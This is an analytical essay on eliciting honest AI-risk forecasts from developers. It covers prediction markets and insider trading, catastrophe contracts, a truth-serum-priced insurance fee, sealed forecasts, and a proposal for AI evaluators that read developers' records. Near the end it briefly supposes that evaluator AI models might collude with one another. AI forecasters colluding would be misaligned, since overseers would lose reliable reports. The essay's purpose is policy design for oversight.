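A developer's stake in its own forecast would matter less if its staff could reveal what they know without going through the company. They could do this by trading on prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The two largest platforms, Polymarket and Kalshi, already list contracts about AI developers.

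### How a price becomes a forecast

Suppose a contract on OpenAI releasing GPT-7 by 30 June costs 62 cents. Someone who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain 8 cents by buying it, and someone who puts it at 50% expects to gain 12 cents by selling it. Their trades move the price until neither side wants to add more money, so people read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance.

This reading is only approximate. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) notes that a price may differ from traders' average belief, depending on their budgets and preferences. Suppose a contract trades at 10 cents, and its traders all stake the same sum and care only about expected profit. A dollar buys ten "yes" contracts or about 1.1 "no" contracts, so the two sides match when a tenth of the traders buy "yes". If those buyers are certain of the event and everyone else thinks 10% is slightly too high, the average belief is about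 19%. If the buyers instead think 10% is slightly too low and everyone else thinks the event is impossible, the average is about 1%.

Prices still forecast fairly well in practice. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, by the law professors Macey and Enriques (2026), cites a study of more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts that found prices informative but biased at the extremes. Cheap contracts paid out substantially less often than their prices implied. A price of 3 cents therefore probably overstates the chance of the event, which is a problem for forecasting catastrophes because their prices should always be low.

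Insiders can make a price much more accurate. A contract on the winner of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize rose from below 2 cents to well above 70 cents in the hours before the announcement, and the Norwegian Nobel Institute investigated whether someone had leaked the name. Macey and Enriques think the Institute had a problem but the market was working as it should. A developer's staff could also make AI forecasts more accurate. For example, an OpenAI employee who had seen o3's early results could have corrected the price if traders, like the experts, had expected AI to succeed on the virology test later than it did.

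### What insiders cost everyone else

Many markets rely on market makers, dealers who always offer to buy at one price and sell at a higher one. A market maker loses money to traders who know the outcome, and can't tell which traders those are. Economists call this problem adverse selection, and Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom analysed it in 1985.

In a simple model, the event has an even chance of happening. A share *m* of traders know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. Competition drives the market maker's expected profit to zero, as *Information thermodynamics of financial markets* (2020) explains. The market maker's selling price must therefore equal the probability of the event given that a trader has just asked to buy.

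If the event is going to happen, all the insiders buy and so do half of the others, so the chance that the next trader buys is *m* + (1 − *m*)/2, or (1 + *m*)/2. If it isn't going to happen, only half of the uninformed traders buy, and the chance is (1 − *m*)/2. Since both outcomes were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

selling price = (1 + *m*)/2, buying price = (1 − *m*)/2, gap = *m*.

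When 20% of traders are insiders, the market maker sells a contract at 60 cents and buys it at 40 cents. An uninformed trader who buys pays 60 cents for a contract worth 50 cents on average. Out of every hundred traders, the eighty uninformed ones lose 10 cents each, or $8 in total, and the twenty insiders gain 40 cents each, which is also $8.

Some of the losers will leave, which raises the share of insiders and widens the gap for those who stay.

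| Uninformed traders for every 20 insiders | Market maker sells at | Market maker buys at | Average loss of an uninformed trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 cents | 40 cents | 10 cents |
| 40 | 67 cents | 33 cents | 17 cents |
| 20 | 75 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| 0 | $1 | 0 cents | – |

In the last row, nobody can profit from trading, so outsiders learn nothing from the price even though every remaining trader knows the answer. The effect is weaker when insiders know the odds but not the outcome. If they know whether the chance is 70% or 30%, a 20% share of insiders creates a gap of only 8 cents.

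The market maker also learns from the insiders' trades. If insiders make up 20% of traders, each purchase multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each sale divides them by 1.5. If the event is going to happen, thirty orders will include about eighteen purchases and twelve sales, enough to raise the price from 50% to about 92% and shrink the gap to 6 cents. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) confirms that the gap in this model narrows as trading goes on, although real gaps narrow more slowly. But *Price-Setting of Market Makers* (2012) points out that a market maker that starts with a very wide gap sees few trades to learn from. Insiders therefore help only if enough uninformed traders stay while the price adjusts.

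### Insiders on Polymarket

Insiders don't seem to be the main reason that prediction markets are accurate. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram summarises his team's research on 1.7 million Polymarket accounts. About 3% of them cause most of the price movement towards the right answer, and the majority's losses pay for it. According to Macey and Enriques, this skilled minority mostly uses public information, and each account trades in 78 markets on average.

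The same research flagged 967 accounts as likely insiders. These accounts made up 0.2% of trading volume and appeared in 6% of markets. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) attributes a count of 1,950 to the same team, so the number probably depends a lot on the method. If the insiders' trades were all in that 6% of markets, and those markets were of average size, insiders would account for about 3% of the volume there. The simple model would then give a gap of about 3 cents, which most bettors would tolerate.

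Insider trading could be much worse than average in contracts about AI developers, because the markets are small and dozens of employees may know a launch date. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a certain date. Capability forecasts and Abaluck's template take this form.

Macey and Enriques are not very worried about wider gaps. They argue that a recreational bettor who leaves loses some entertainment, whereas wide gaps in the stock market raise the cost of financing companies. But they also report that less skilled bettors supply about 70% of Polymarket's volume, and that their losses reward the people who research the answers. If those bettors leave a market on AI capabilities, the researchers may leave too. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* describes the opposite possibility,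 that a small market performs better without bettors who push prices away from the truth. On balance, a few insiders in a busy market probably improve the forecast, while many insiders in a small market may cause it to collapse.

### The OpenAI dismissal

In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee over bets on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, had told staff that the employee used confidential OpenAI information "in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)", according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. A spokesperson said company policy prohibits employees from using such information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or the trades.

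Wired also published an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, which flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, including the release dates of Sora and GPT-5. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. In November 2023, two days after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, another new account bet that he would return. It made more than $16,000 and never bet again.

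These patterns are suspicious, but they don't show that any of the accounts belonged to OpenAI staff. Contractors, business partners and journalists can learn launch dates too, and Unusual Whales selected accounts partly because they were new and had made large bets. Such evidence can be weak. Macey and Enriques describe a broader screen by Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir, which flagged about 198,000 suspicious positions whose outcomes are known. The prices traders paid implied that 74.4% of these positions would win, and 75.0% did. Only the most suspicious positions won clearly more often than their prices implied.

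### Staff bans and federal rules

OpenAI was unusual in having an explicit rule. For *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026), Semafor asked more than 100 companies, including banks, about their rules and found that few had one. Google didn't comment. In May 2026, federal prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using confidential search rankings to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reported a similar restriction at Apple in November. Press coverage of the OpenAI case doesn't show whether Anthropic, Meta or xAI has an equivalent rule, though an ordinary confidentiality agreement might cover such bets anyway.

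Goldman Sachs bans staff from certain contracts on financial markets and politics even if they have no inside information, according to Reuters' *Wall Street banks rule on staff betting on prediction markets, sources say*. In early 2026, the two largest prediction platforms changed their rules to stop people from trading contracts tied to their employers. These rules keep markets attractive to outsiders by excluding the people who know most, so employees who obey them can't trade to correct a mistaken price.

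American law is narrower than the platforms' rules. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) relies on Rule 180.1, adopted in 2011. The rule prohibits trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, but allows people to trade on an advantage they obtained lawfully. The lawyer de Silva (2026), in *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet*, doubts that the rule is ready to police prediction markets.

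Two rules that the CFTC issued late in 2026 do not require AI developers to reveal what they know. On 23 November it published permanent data-reporting requirements, some of which take effect no earlier than July 2027 (National Law Review, *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). On 4 December it finalized a rule asserting its authority to approve certain controversial contracts (Keely, *CFTC Rule Adds New Twist To Prediction Markets' Legal Brawl*, 2026).

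Rule 180.1 is also a poor fit for the company itself. A developer that bet on its own launch date would be using its own information, so it would not have betrayed anyone's confidence. It could also decide the result of the bet. Tom Rietz, a board member of the Iowa Electronic Market, a long-running academic prediction market, told the Tippie College of Business (2026) that the real issue is "insider control". The CFTC can still act if there is deception. In July 2026 it settled with the former congressman George Santos, who had bet on whether he would attend the State of the Union address and, at the same time, posted misleading statements about his plans.

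### Why contracts on catastrophe are weak anyway

A contract on human extinction would not work even if the exchange kept insiders out. Nobody could collect on the bet afterwards, just as nobody could collect a scoring penalty, so its price would be close to zero whatever traders believed. An exchange could still pay out after a smaller disaster.

Long contracts also tie up money. Suppose a contract on a million deaths settles in three years and traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A guaranteed $1 in three years is worth 89 cents today, so even someone who thinks the disaster impossible won't pay more than 89 cents for "no", or sell "yes" for less than 11 cents. A trader who believes the risk is 2% won't pay even 2 cents for "yes". Between 2 and 11 cents, neither side wants to trade, and an old price of 8 cents could stay listed without anyone believing the risk is 8%. *Can Interest-Bearing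 Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) considers paying traders interest on their positions, which would narrow this range.

People sometimes accept a poor price for protection against a risk, as they do with insurance. Such buyers could bring money into a catastrophe market, but few would find enough protection there. The outstanding contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi's American platform are worth less than $500 million in total. If all of that paid out after a disaster that killed a million people, it would come to less than $500 per death. Macey and Enriques add that the contracts suit most businesses poorly because they settle on a public event rather than a firm's own losses.

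Kalshi's early COVID-19 markets averaged only $8,000 each in trading, according to Asterisk (2026). A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one contract implied a 3% chance that German cases would exceed a certain level, and they did. One such miss is little evidence of poor forecasting, but Asterisk counts several big misses and found no hospital system or government agency that had adopted the forecasts.

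A contract on catastrophe could also reward someone for causing one. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was funding a market on events in the Middle East, and one example presented to Congress concerned a biological attack on Israel. Critics pointed out that a terrorist could buy "yes" and then attack, and the project ended within days of the press exposing it. Macey and Enriques would allow most prediction contracts but think the one on a biological attack is clearly unacceptable. The same objection applies to a contract on GPT-7 helping to kill a million people, because a buyer might also have access to GPT-7.

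### Paying for a market without trading in it

In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (2026), Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh propose that AI developers, big technology companies and philanthropists fund markets on AI's capabilities and its effects on jobs. They don't propose contracts on catastrophe. They argue that new markets have trouble attracting traders, because traders avoid markets with wide gaps between buying and selling prices, and those gaps stay wide without traders.

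A funder can break this deadlock by offering to trade on both sides, but it risks losing money on the contracts it holds. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh prefer sponsorship, in which the funder deposits money and the platform pays it to traders who post offers that narrow the gap between buying and selling prices. The funder doesn't need to hold contracts, and the traders still risk their own money on the outcome. Polymarket already allows this.

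They also give four tests of a good contract. Anyone must be able to verify the result. The data behind it must remain available and comparable for the life of the contract. No trader should be able to change the result cheaply. Enough people must care about the question to trade on it. The table applies these tests to three possible contracts about AI risk.

| Test | A million deaths that GPT-7 helped to cause | A developer reaches its own next biological tier by 2028 | Any model passes a set score on an independent biology test by 2028 |
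|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | No, because investigators may dispute the cause | Only if the developer announces it | Yes |
| Stable data | Death counts yes, causes no | No, because the developer writes the tier and chooses what to disclose | Yes, if the tester keeps the same test |
| Hard to manipulate | Mostly, but an attacker could profit | No, because the developer decides when to test | Partly, because a developer can withhold its model |
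| Attracts traders | Probably | Probably few | Perhaps, with sponsorship |

The third contract is the most practical, and money could make it more informative. Asterisk found that among prediction markets lasting at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but it found no significant relationship among shorter ones. This is only a correlation, and popular questions may also be easier to predict. Existing AI markets have had about $25 million in total trading, and Asterisk considers them too low-quality to guide decisions. Many are bets on which company will have the best model on a certain date, and Kalshi settles its weekly ones by users' votes on a public website.

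A developer that sponsors a prediction market without trading in it has one less conflict of interest, because it doesn't gain when a contract pays out. It still has reasons to skew the forecasts, since a high price on a dangerous capability could bring regulation. It can do so by choosing which questions to fund, proposing easy tests, or withdrawing its money when a price becomes embarrassing. An independent body could reduce this problem by choosing the questions and holding several years' funding in advance.

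A sponsor could also trade secretly through someone else. Macey and Enriques report that attempts to manipulate political markets have usually moved prices only briefly, and that in experiments informed traders profited at the manipulator's expense by correcting the price. However, *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that well-funded traders can keep prices distorted for meaningful periods, and cites a $45 million bet that temporarily raised Donald Trump's odds in 2024. A developer's commercial stake could easily exceed all the money in a market on a biology test. The developer's own staff would be best able to correct the price, but the rules forbid them to trade.

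A more basic difficulty with sponsorship is that the subsidy can end up with insiders. In the earlier example, a sponsor could pay market makers 10 cents per trade to close the gap completely, so that uninformed traders could buy and sell at 50 cents. But insiders make one trade in five and would gain 50 cents on each, so the whole subsidy would go to them. The developer would be paying for leaks, quite possibly from its own staff. If insiders stayed away, the sponsorship would mostly reward better analysis of public information, which is useful but leaves out the private test results. *CFTC Proposes Prediction Market Incentive, Marketing Rules* (Jarvis and Keely, 2026) reported on 3 December that the CFTC had proposed standards for platforms' incentive programmes, which could also affect how sponsorship works.

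### A market inside the company

A developer could instead authorize and fund a market for its own staff. Google had such a market in 2005 and built its current one in 2020. Microsoft and the CIA have also experimented with internal markets, according to Asterisk, though all these trials were small.

An internal market has no crowd of uninformed bettors to lose money, so the company has to supply the rewards. It can do so with an automated market maker designed by the economist Robin Hanson, which always offers to trade and has a limited maximum loss. A trader who moves its price from *p* to *r* eventually receives

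*b* ln(*r*/*p*) if the event happens, and *b* ln[(1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)] if it doesn't,

where *b* sets the size of the rewards and a negative amount is a loss. If the price starts at 50% and *b* is $10,000, the company can lose at most $6,931 on a question. A hundred questions would cost it no more than about $693,000. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that markets of this kind were more accurate than ones that match buyers with sellers, especially on questions with little trading.

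Insiders can expect to earn much more from questions about capabilities than from questions about catastrophe. An employee who correctly believes that a model has a 90% chance of passing a test can move the price from 50% to 90% and expect to earn about $3,700. An employee who correctly believes that the risk of a catastrophe is 3% can move the price from 1% to 3% and expect to earn only $132 on average. The employee loses $204 if nothing happens and gains almost $11,000 if the catastrophe occurs and the company can still pay.

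Internal markets would also need to exclude people who can decide the result, such as the manager who sets a launch date. Staff often own shares in their employer, which creates another problem. If the company published its internal prices, an employee whose shares would lose $10,000 when the stated risk rose from 1% to 3% would have little reason to correct the price for $132. Keeping the prices inside the company would remove most of that pressure, but outsiders would learn nothing. The company could still share them confidentially with the EU's AI Office or an outside auditor, who could also check that it hadn't dropped awkward questions. The company would need another method for the catastrophe itself, which a market can't usefully settle, such as a survey that pays for honesty without waiting for the outcome.

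## Ways to get honest forecasts out of developers

A survey can reward forecasters before anyone knows whether a catastrophe will happen, because it can compare their answers with one another instead of with the outcome. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that a government use such a survey to set fees for AI developers, and require the developers to answer it. Abaluck would instead have outside AI systems read a developer's records and make the forecast, so the developer would not have to give one.

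### Insurance priced by a survey

Because nobody can collect damages after a large enough disaster and private insurers won't cover one, Trout proposes a government insurance programme that developers would have to join. Each developer would pay a fee for every training run above a threshold of "effective compute" (computing operations, adjusted for improvements in algorithms), and the government would cover the claims. The developer would pay before training, so it couldn't escape the cost by going bankrupt afterwards. Trout accepts that the government couldn't pay any claims after an extinction, but the fee would still work as a tax on risk.

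The United States has charged nuclear power operators fees for similar cover. It calculated them by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by fixed numbers, so an operator couldn't lower its fee by running the plant more carefully. Trout wants the AI fee to depend on the actual risk. A government agency would estimate how much damage each type of disaster would do, and the probabilities would come from the survey. For example, if respondents put the chance that a training run leads to a $1 trillion disaster at 0.01%, a fee equal to the expected damage would be $100 million.

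The survey might be annual, with fees fixed between surveys. Developers would have to answer the latest survey before training a new frontier model. In Trout's sample question, respondents estimate how likely a model trained with a given amount of compute is to cause a given disaster within a given period. Most respondents would be independent experts, and the fees could help pay for safety research.

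The law professor Gabriel Weil had suggested that courts instead award punitive damages for smaller accidents that indicate a risk of uninsurable ones. Trout objects that judges and juries would have to estimate how strongly each accident indicates such a risk, and that developers might consider lawyers a safer investment than safety measures. He also argues that a survey protects secrets, since a developer can report what its test results imply about the risk without sharing the results.

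### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Trout would pay respondents with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that the MIT psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent chooses an answer from a list and predicts what percentage of respondents will choose each one. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer as

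score = ln(*x*/*y*),

where *x* is the share of respondents who chose the answer and *y* is the geometric mean of the shares that respondents predicted. (The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product.)

Suppose everyone predicts that 20% of respondents will choose "high risk", but 30% do. Each "high risk" answer scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. The other 70% choose "low risk", compared with a predicted 80%, and each of their answers scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. At $10,000 a point, a "high risk" answer earns $4,055 and a "low risk" answer loses $1,335. The method can therefore pay people more for a minority answer than for agreeing with the majority.

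The full method also scores the predictions, with another logarithmic formula. A perfect prediction scores zero, and the prediction in this example scores

0.30 × ln(0.20/0.30) + 0.70 × ln(0.80/0.70) = −0.028,

which costs every respondent $282. With a hundred respondents, the thirty who chose "high risk" then gain $3,773 each and the seventy who chose "low risk" lose $1,617 each. Both groups' totals come to about $113,000, so the scores only move money between respondents. An organiser would have to add a flat fee to persuade people to take part.

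Experts do best by answering honestly because their own opinions are evidence about other people's. Suppose that either 40% of experts have seen alarming evidence or only 10% have, and that both cases are equally likely at first. An expert who has seen such evidence should raise the probability of the 40% case to 80%, and so expect 34% of experts to be alarmed. An expert who hasn't seen any should expect 22%. The alarmed expert therefore expects the others' predictions to be too low and "high risk" to be surprisingly common.

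| Expert | Expected score for "high risk" | Expected score for "low risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen alarming evidence | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Has not | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Both experts do best by answering honestly if they expect everyone else to be honest too. In other equilibria, respondents coordinate on false answers and earn at least as much.

### What the fee does to the answers

A developer that has to pay the fee has a strong reason to choose "low risk". Suppose the survey has a hundred respondents, and each "high risk" answer adds $5 million to every developer's fee. A developer that has seen alarming evidence would save $5 million by lying but lose 0.30 points. To offset this, the survey would have to pay about $17 million a point. Trout suggests scaling up the payments dramatically, but at that rate, an independent expert who honestly answered "high risk" would lose about $14 million if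 only 10% of experts turned out to be alarmed. The government would presumably have to reserve the high rate for developers.

Trout's alternative is to calculate each developer's fee without using its own answer, so that it would save nothing by understating the risk. He argues that this puts developers in a prisoner's dilemma. They could save money if they all answered "low risk", but each would do better individually by raising its competitors' fees.

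But a developer can raise its competitors' fees by reporting high risk even when it believes the risk is low. With five developers, this false answer costs the other four $20 million in total. If the developer gains 10 cents for each dollar its competitors lose, the lie is worth $2 million to it. A developer that has seen nothing alarming would lose 0.35 points by lying, so keeping it honest would take a payment of almost $6 million a point, about a third of the earlier figure. Leaving out the developer's own answer therefore weakens its reason to lie, but gives it a reason to overstate the risk rather than understate it. Outsiders may not know whether a given answer is too high or too low.

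Developers might also learn to answer "low risk" year after year without discussing it. Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers, which should deter explicit agreements. A habit that five companies reached separately would be much harder to prove. He would also bar participants from surveying experts shortly before the official survey, because they could base their predictions on the results instead of their own knowledge.

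An even bigger problem is that leaving out a developer's answer when setting its own fee discards its private information where that information matters most. If one developer's tests show that its new model is dangerous, its honest answer raises everyone's fee except its own. Asking separate questions about each company's models wouldn't help, because the answer from the only respondent that had seen the tests would still be left out.

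Including a large majority of independent experts has a similar drawback. Trout wants this majority so that respondents can expect most others to be honest. But if 95 of the hundred respondents are independent, the five developers can change the share of "high risk" answers by at most five percentage points, however much they know.

### A respondent with unique knowledge

The Bayesian Truth Serum assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs and then receive comparable information. A developer that has tested an unreleased model doesn't fit this assumption well, because it may learn a lot about the model from its tests without learning anything about how others will answer.

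Imagine a large survey in which everyone correctly expects 10% of respondents to choose "high risk". A developer privately discovers that its model can guide a novice through making a virus. If it still expects 10% of respondents to choose "high risk", that choice will score ln(0.10/0.10) = 0, and "low risk" will also score zero. The developer would earn the same for lying as for telling the truth, so even a tiny effect on its fee or reputation would decide its answer. Multiplying the payments by a thousand wouldn't change that, because both scores would still be zero.

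The method would work better if developers tended to discover the same hazards at about the same time, because one company's alarming result would then suggest that its competitors had seen something similar. But the useful respondents would be the developers, who are few and all have a stake in the answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 methods of this kind, including variants that need only two or three respondents. Those variants solve the problem of sample size, but the respondents would still have a conflict of interest.

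Lehmann's analysis assumes that respondents care only about how the organiser evaluates their answers, not what the organiser does with them. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) notes the same assumption in the wider literature. Lehmann adds that advisers who care about the final decision behave very differently and need different incentives. Developers whose fees depend on the survey are in the same position as those advisers, and the earlier formula describes their incentive to shade their answers.

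The answer to Trout's question is also a probability, but the Bayesian Truth Serum requires respondents to choose from a short list of answers. The organisers would have to offer ranges, such as 0.1% to 1%. A developer whose estimate had tripled from 0.3% to 0.9% would then give the same answer as before.

### What experiments have found

Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking people which names and terms on a list they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist, so anyone who claimed to know them was lying or careless. In their first experiment, with 133 participants, the researchers offered some people 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. They told others that a scoring system rewarded honesty and that the top third of scorers would win $25. Some participants got both offers.

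| What participants were offered | Share of invented items they claimed to recognise |
|---|---|
| Neither offer | 20% |
| Payment for claiming to recognise items | 42% |
| Truth serum | 14% |
| Both | 14% |

The truth serum completely offset the temptation to exaggerate, which is encouraging for Trout. But Weaver and Prelec had deliberately made the temptation smaller than the reward for honesty. A participant who claimed to recognise everything would have earned an extra $4.17, while an honest one had a one-in-three chance of $25, worth $8.33 on average. A developer facing a $100 million fee would gain more from lying than from honesty, unless the government paid it an extraordinary amount for its survey answers.

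It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the scoring and how much from telling people that honesty pays. In another experiment, Weaver and Prelec paid 27 people by their scores without explaining the system. These participants claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% in an unscored group from an earlier experiment and 13% among people who had heard the explanation. The 27 participants became more honest as they went along, apparently because they saw what each answer earned.

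Lehmann's review finds that most experiments on the method have tested the effect of telling participants that honesty will maximise their pay, rather than the effect of the payment formula itself. The assurance is true only if other people are honest and the theory's assumptions hold. Lehmann calls giving it the "intimidation method" and concludes that it works fairly reliably. A developer's economists, however, would check the formula themselves rather than trust the government's assurance.

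In one study, students voted on whether to donate money to a public good. When the donation was real, 40% voted for it, and when it was hypothetical, 81% did. Telling students that they would earn more by answering honestly lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%. It also worked only on women and on people who were new to such experiments, so it may not work well on a panel of experienced, mostly male AI experts.

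In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to repeat an earlier finding that the truth serum changed people's answers to psychology and philosophy questions. They found no significant difference between participants paid by the truth serum and participants paid simply for finishing. They designed the study to detect effects about as large as those found earlier, and they don't rule out smaller ones. The questions asked for opinions that nobody had a strong reason to lie about, so the result doesn't show that the method fails when people are strongly tempted to lie.

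Peer prediction, a related method, pays people according to how well their answers predict someone else's. In one experiment, participants who played a simple version many times soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more than honest ones. People paid a flat fee told the truth more often. This result is more worrying for an annual survey, because developers would also take part repeatedly. They would do so less often than the participants did, but with much more money at stake and professional help.

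Trout acknowledges that the method needs more tests, and Lehmann concluded in 2024 that organisations should not adopt such methods yet. Simpler alternatives have done better in some trials. Under reciprocal scoring, for example, a group's pay depends on how close its median forecast is to another group's. In a trial with 1,284 participants, people asked to predict superforecasters' answers made significantly better forecasts than people on flat pay, and did almost as well as people paid according to the real outcomes. Reciprocal scoring could be a good way to pay the independent experts in Trout's survey, but it would discourage a developer from reporting anything the other group couldn't know.

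Choice-matching links a question that nobody can settle to one that will be settled soon. For example, a survey could ask for the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic by 2035 and the probability that a model will pass a certain biology test next year. Respondents would earn money for the accuracy of their own forecast about the test, and for the accuracy of the test forecasts made by everyone who gave the same answer about the epidemic. If a developer thinks people who share its view of the epidemic will forecast the test best, it should want to be grouped with them, and so should answer honestly.

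The answers to two paired questions can easily diverge. When researchers in Warsaw paired a question about paying for solar panels with one about paying for trees, only 54% of the people they surveyed thought the two preferences went together, and 25% thought they were opposed. Similarly, a developer might expect its model to pass the biology test but still put the epidemic risk very low because it trusts its safeguards.

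### Reading the records instead of asking

Abaluck's proposal of June 2026 avoids the question of how to pay developers for honesty by having someone else make the forecasts. A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting systems on top of leading AI models. These "evaluators" would have read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. They would independently estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months, assuming current and planned research continues. Prices on public prediction markets would be one of their inputs.

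The evaluators' probabilities would appear on a dashboard, and regulators would receive a sealed explanation of each. Developers above a certain size or capability would have to keep records that auditors could check. They would also need permission for any training run or release with a forecast risk above set levels. A human panel might take weeks to reconsider its forecasts after a surprising test result, while AI evaluators could do it within hours.

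Abaluck thinks the most natural response to a probability crossing its threshold would be to pause further development of frontier models while human experts audited their safety. He leaves the actual thresholds for separate analysis, but suppose the threshold for a deadly epidemic within twelve months is 1%. On 10 March a test shows that a new model can help novices make a virus, and the forecast rises from 0.4% to 1.3%. The regulator orders a pause. The developer improves its safeguards, and by 20 April the evaluators put the risk of resuming work at 0.5%. If the forecast must stay below 1% for thirty days, and it does, the developer can restart on 20 May.

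This gives a developer a clear way to end a pause, which many proposals for stopping AI development lack. It also gives the developer a reason to reduce the risk instead of arguing about it. Abaluck suggests the headline figure could be the largest of the individual risks. But with a threshold of 1%, three separate risks of 0.6% would then cause no pause, although the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1.8% if the risks were independent.

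Regulators would also need a rule for disagreements between evaluators. If each of five evaluators had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, and any one of them could trigger a pause, false alarms would trigger a pause in about 23% of months. Requiring three of the five to agree would reduce this to about 0.1%, but regulators might then ignore the only evaluator that had noticed a real problem.

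### Trade secrets, missing records and forecasting skill

The most obvious objection is that the evaluators might run on a competitor's model, which could expose a developer's valuable code to that competitor. If a version of Anthropic's Claude read all of OpenAI's code through an ordinary connection, OpenAI could reasonably fear that Anthropic would learn from it. Abaluck would run the evaluators in highly secure environments that can't send anything to outside networks. Only the probabilities and the sealed explanations would leave those environments.

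This should protect the code, if the security holds. The probabilities can still reveal sensitive information, because the validation questions include model release dates. A public 95% forecast that a model will launch within a month would be extremely useful to competitors and traders on Polymarket. Regulators could keep these forecasts confidential until the answers were known.

A developer could also hide information. Abaluck wants severe penalties for wilful concealment that seriously impairs oversight. These penalties would include large civil fines, loss of permission to train or release frontier models, and criminal charges. Regular audits would check that the evaluators were receiving complete records.

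Such heavy penalties are probably necessary. If a pause would cost a developer $2 billion and auditors would catch concealment one time in five, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion to make hiding the evidence unprofitable on average. Ordinary fines rarely come close to that, so most of the deterrence would have to come from the threat that the developer could lose its permission to operate and its executives could go to prison.

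But penalties for hiding records don't apply to records that were never made. Staff who know that an alarming note could shut down their project may discuss the problem in person instead of writing it down, and managers can postpone a test until after a release. The developer's incentive to distort its forecast then becomes an incentive to distort its records, which is harder to measure. Evaluators could partly counter this by raising their own forecasts when a developer had skipped a standard test or suddenly started writing less, much as Grossman's apple buyers assume the worst about an unlabelled box. Careful developers could then keep good records without putting themselves at a disadvantage, while secretive ones would look dangerous.

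Even with complete records, the evaluators might not forecast well enough. Abaluck reports that the best AI models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public but still worse than superforecasters. He argues that this comparison gives both sides the same information, while his evaluators would see things that no outside superforecaster can. Access to the main information that determines the answers may well let a mediocre forecaster beat an excellent one who lacks it. In the example of the hundred test questions, early results alone reduced the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.05.

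The proposal depends on this holding for catastrophes, which Abaluck doesn't claim to have shown. He would first test whether evaluators with inside information beat superforecasters and prediction markets on questions that resolve quickly, such as how much one AI model can speed up the training of another. He cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview made the training of a small neural network about 52 times faster, compared with four times for a skilled human. Researchers could check whether the evaluators predict such results for later models. Until the evaluators match superforecasters, he would supplement the evaluators' frequent forecasts with occasional human ones. He thinks superforecasters who use the AI forecasts might do best for now.

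AI models might also collude with one another, so he would use evaluators from several sources and keep their identities secret from developers.

This design makes much better use of what only the developer knows than Trout's survey does, but it requires far more intrusive powers. Abaluck thinks developers could pilot it voluntarily but that it would eventually need regulation, because developers have too little incentive of their own to reduce extinction risk.

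### Sealed forecasts

As a much easier first step, a developer could record a forecast now and publish it later. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses this method to compare AI forecasters on questions from Polymarket. Each forecaster combines its probabilities with a secret random string and computes a hash of the result, a short code that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original text. It publishes the hash before the deadline and reveals the probabilities and the string afterwards. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the probabilities haven't changed.

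The random string is essential because a single forecast in this system can take only 10,001 values, from 0 to 100% in steps of 0.01 percentage points. Without the string, a competitor could hash every possible forecast within seconds and see which one matched.

A developer could seal its forecast of when it will reach its next biological risk tier by publishing only a cryptographic hash of it, then release the forecast once the date no longer helps competitors. Regulators and customers can't react to a forecast they haven't seen, so the developer has much less reason to distort it. Some reason remains because the forecast will eventually be public. A developer that expects to release its forecast shortly before selling shares to the public will think about how investors will read it. A court could also demand the forecast earlier, and the published hash would prove that it exists.

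Sealed forecasts need strict rules about what a developer must reveal. For a yes-or-no question, a developer could seal one forecast of 5% and another of 95%, then reveal only the better one. It would get an excellent Brier score of 0.0025 every time without knowing anything about the question. An independent register could prevent this by accepting only one forecast per question from each developer and scoring any forecast the developer doesn't reveal as completely wrong.

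Sealing a forecast also defeats part of its purpose, because a warning that nobody can read doesn't help anyone prepare. The developer could give a readable copy to a regulator, who could act on it before the public saw it, but that would bring back the incentive to please the regulator. Sealed forecasts are therefore most useful for building a record on capability questions, and least useful for an urgent warning about the next model.

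### Evaluators inside the companies

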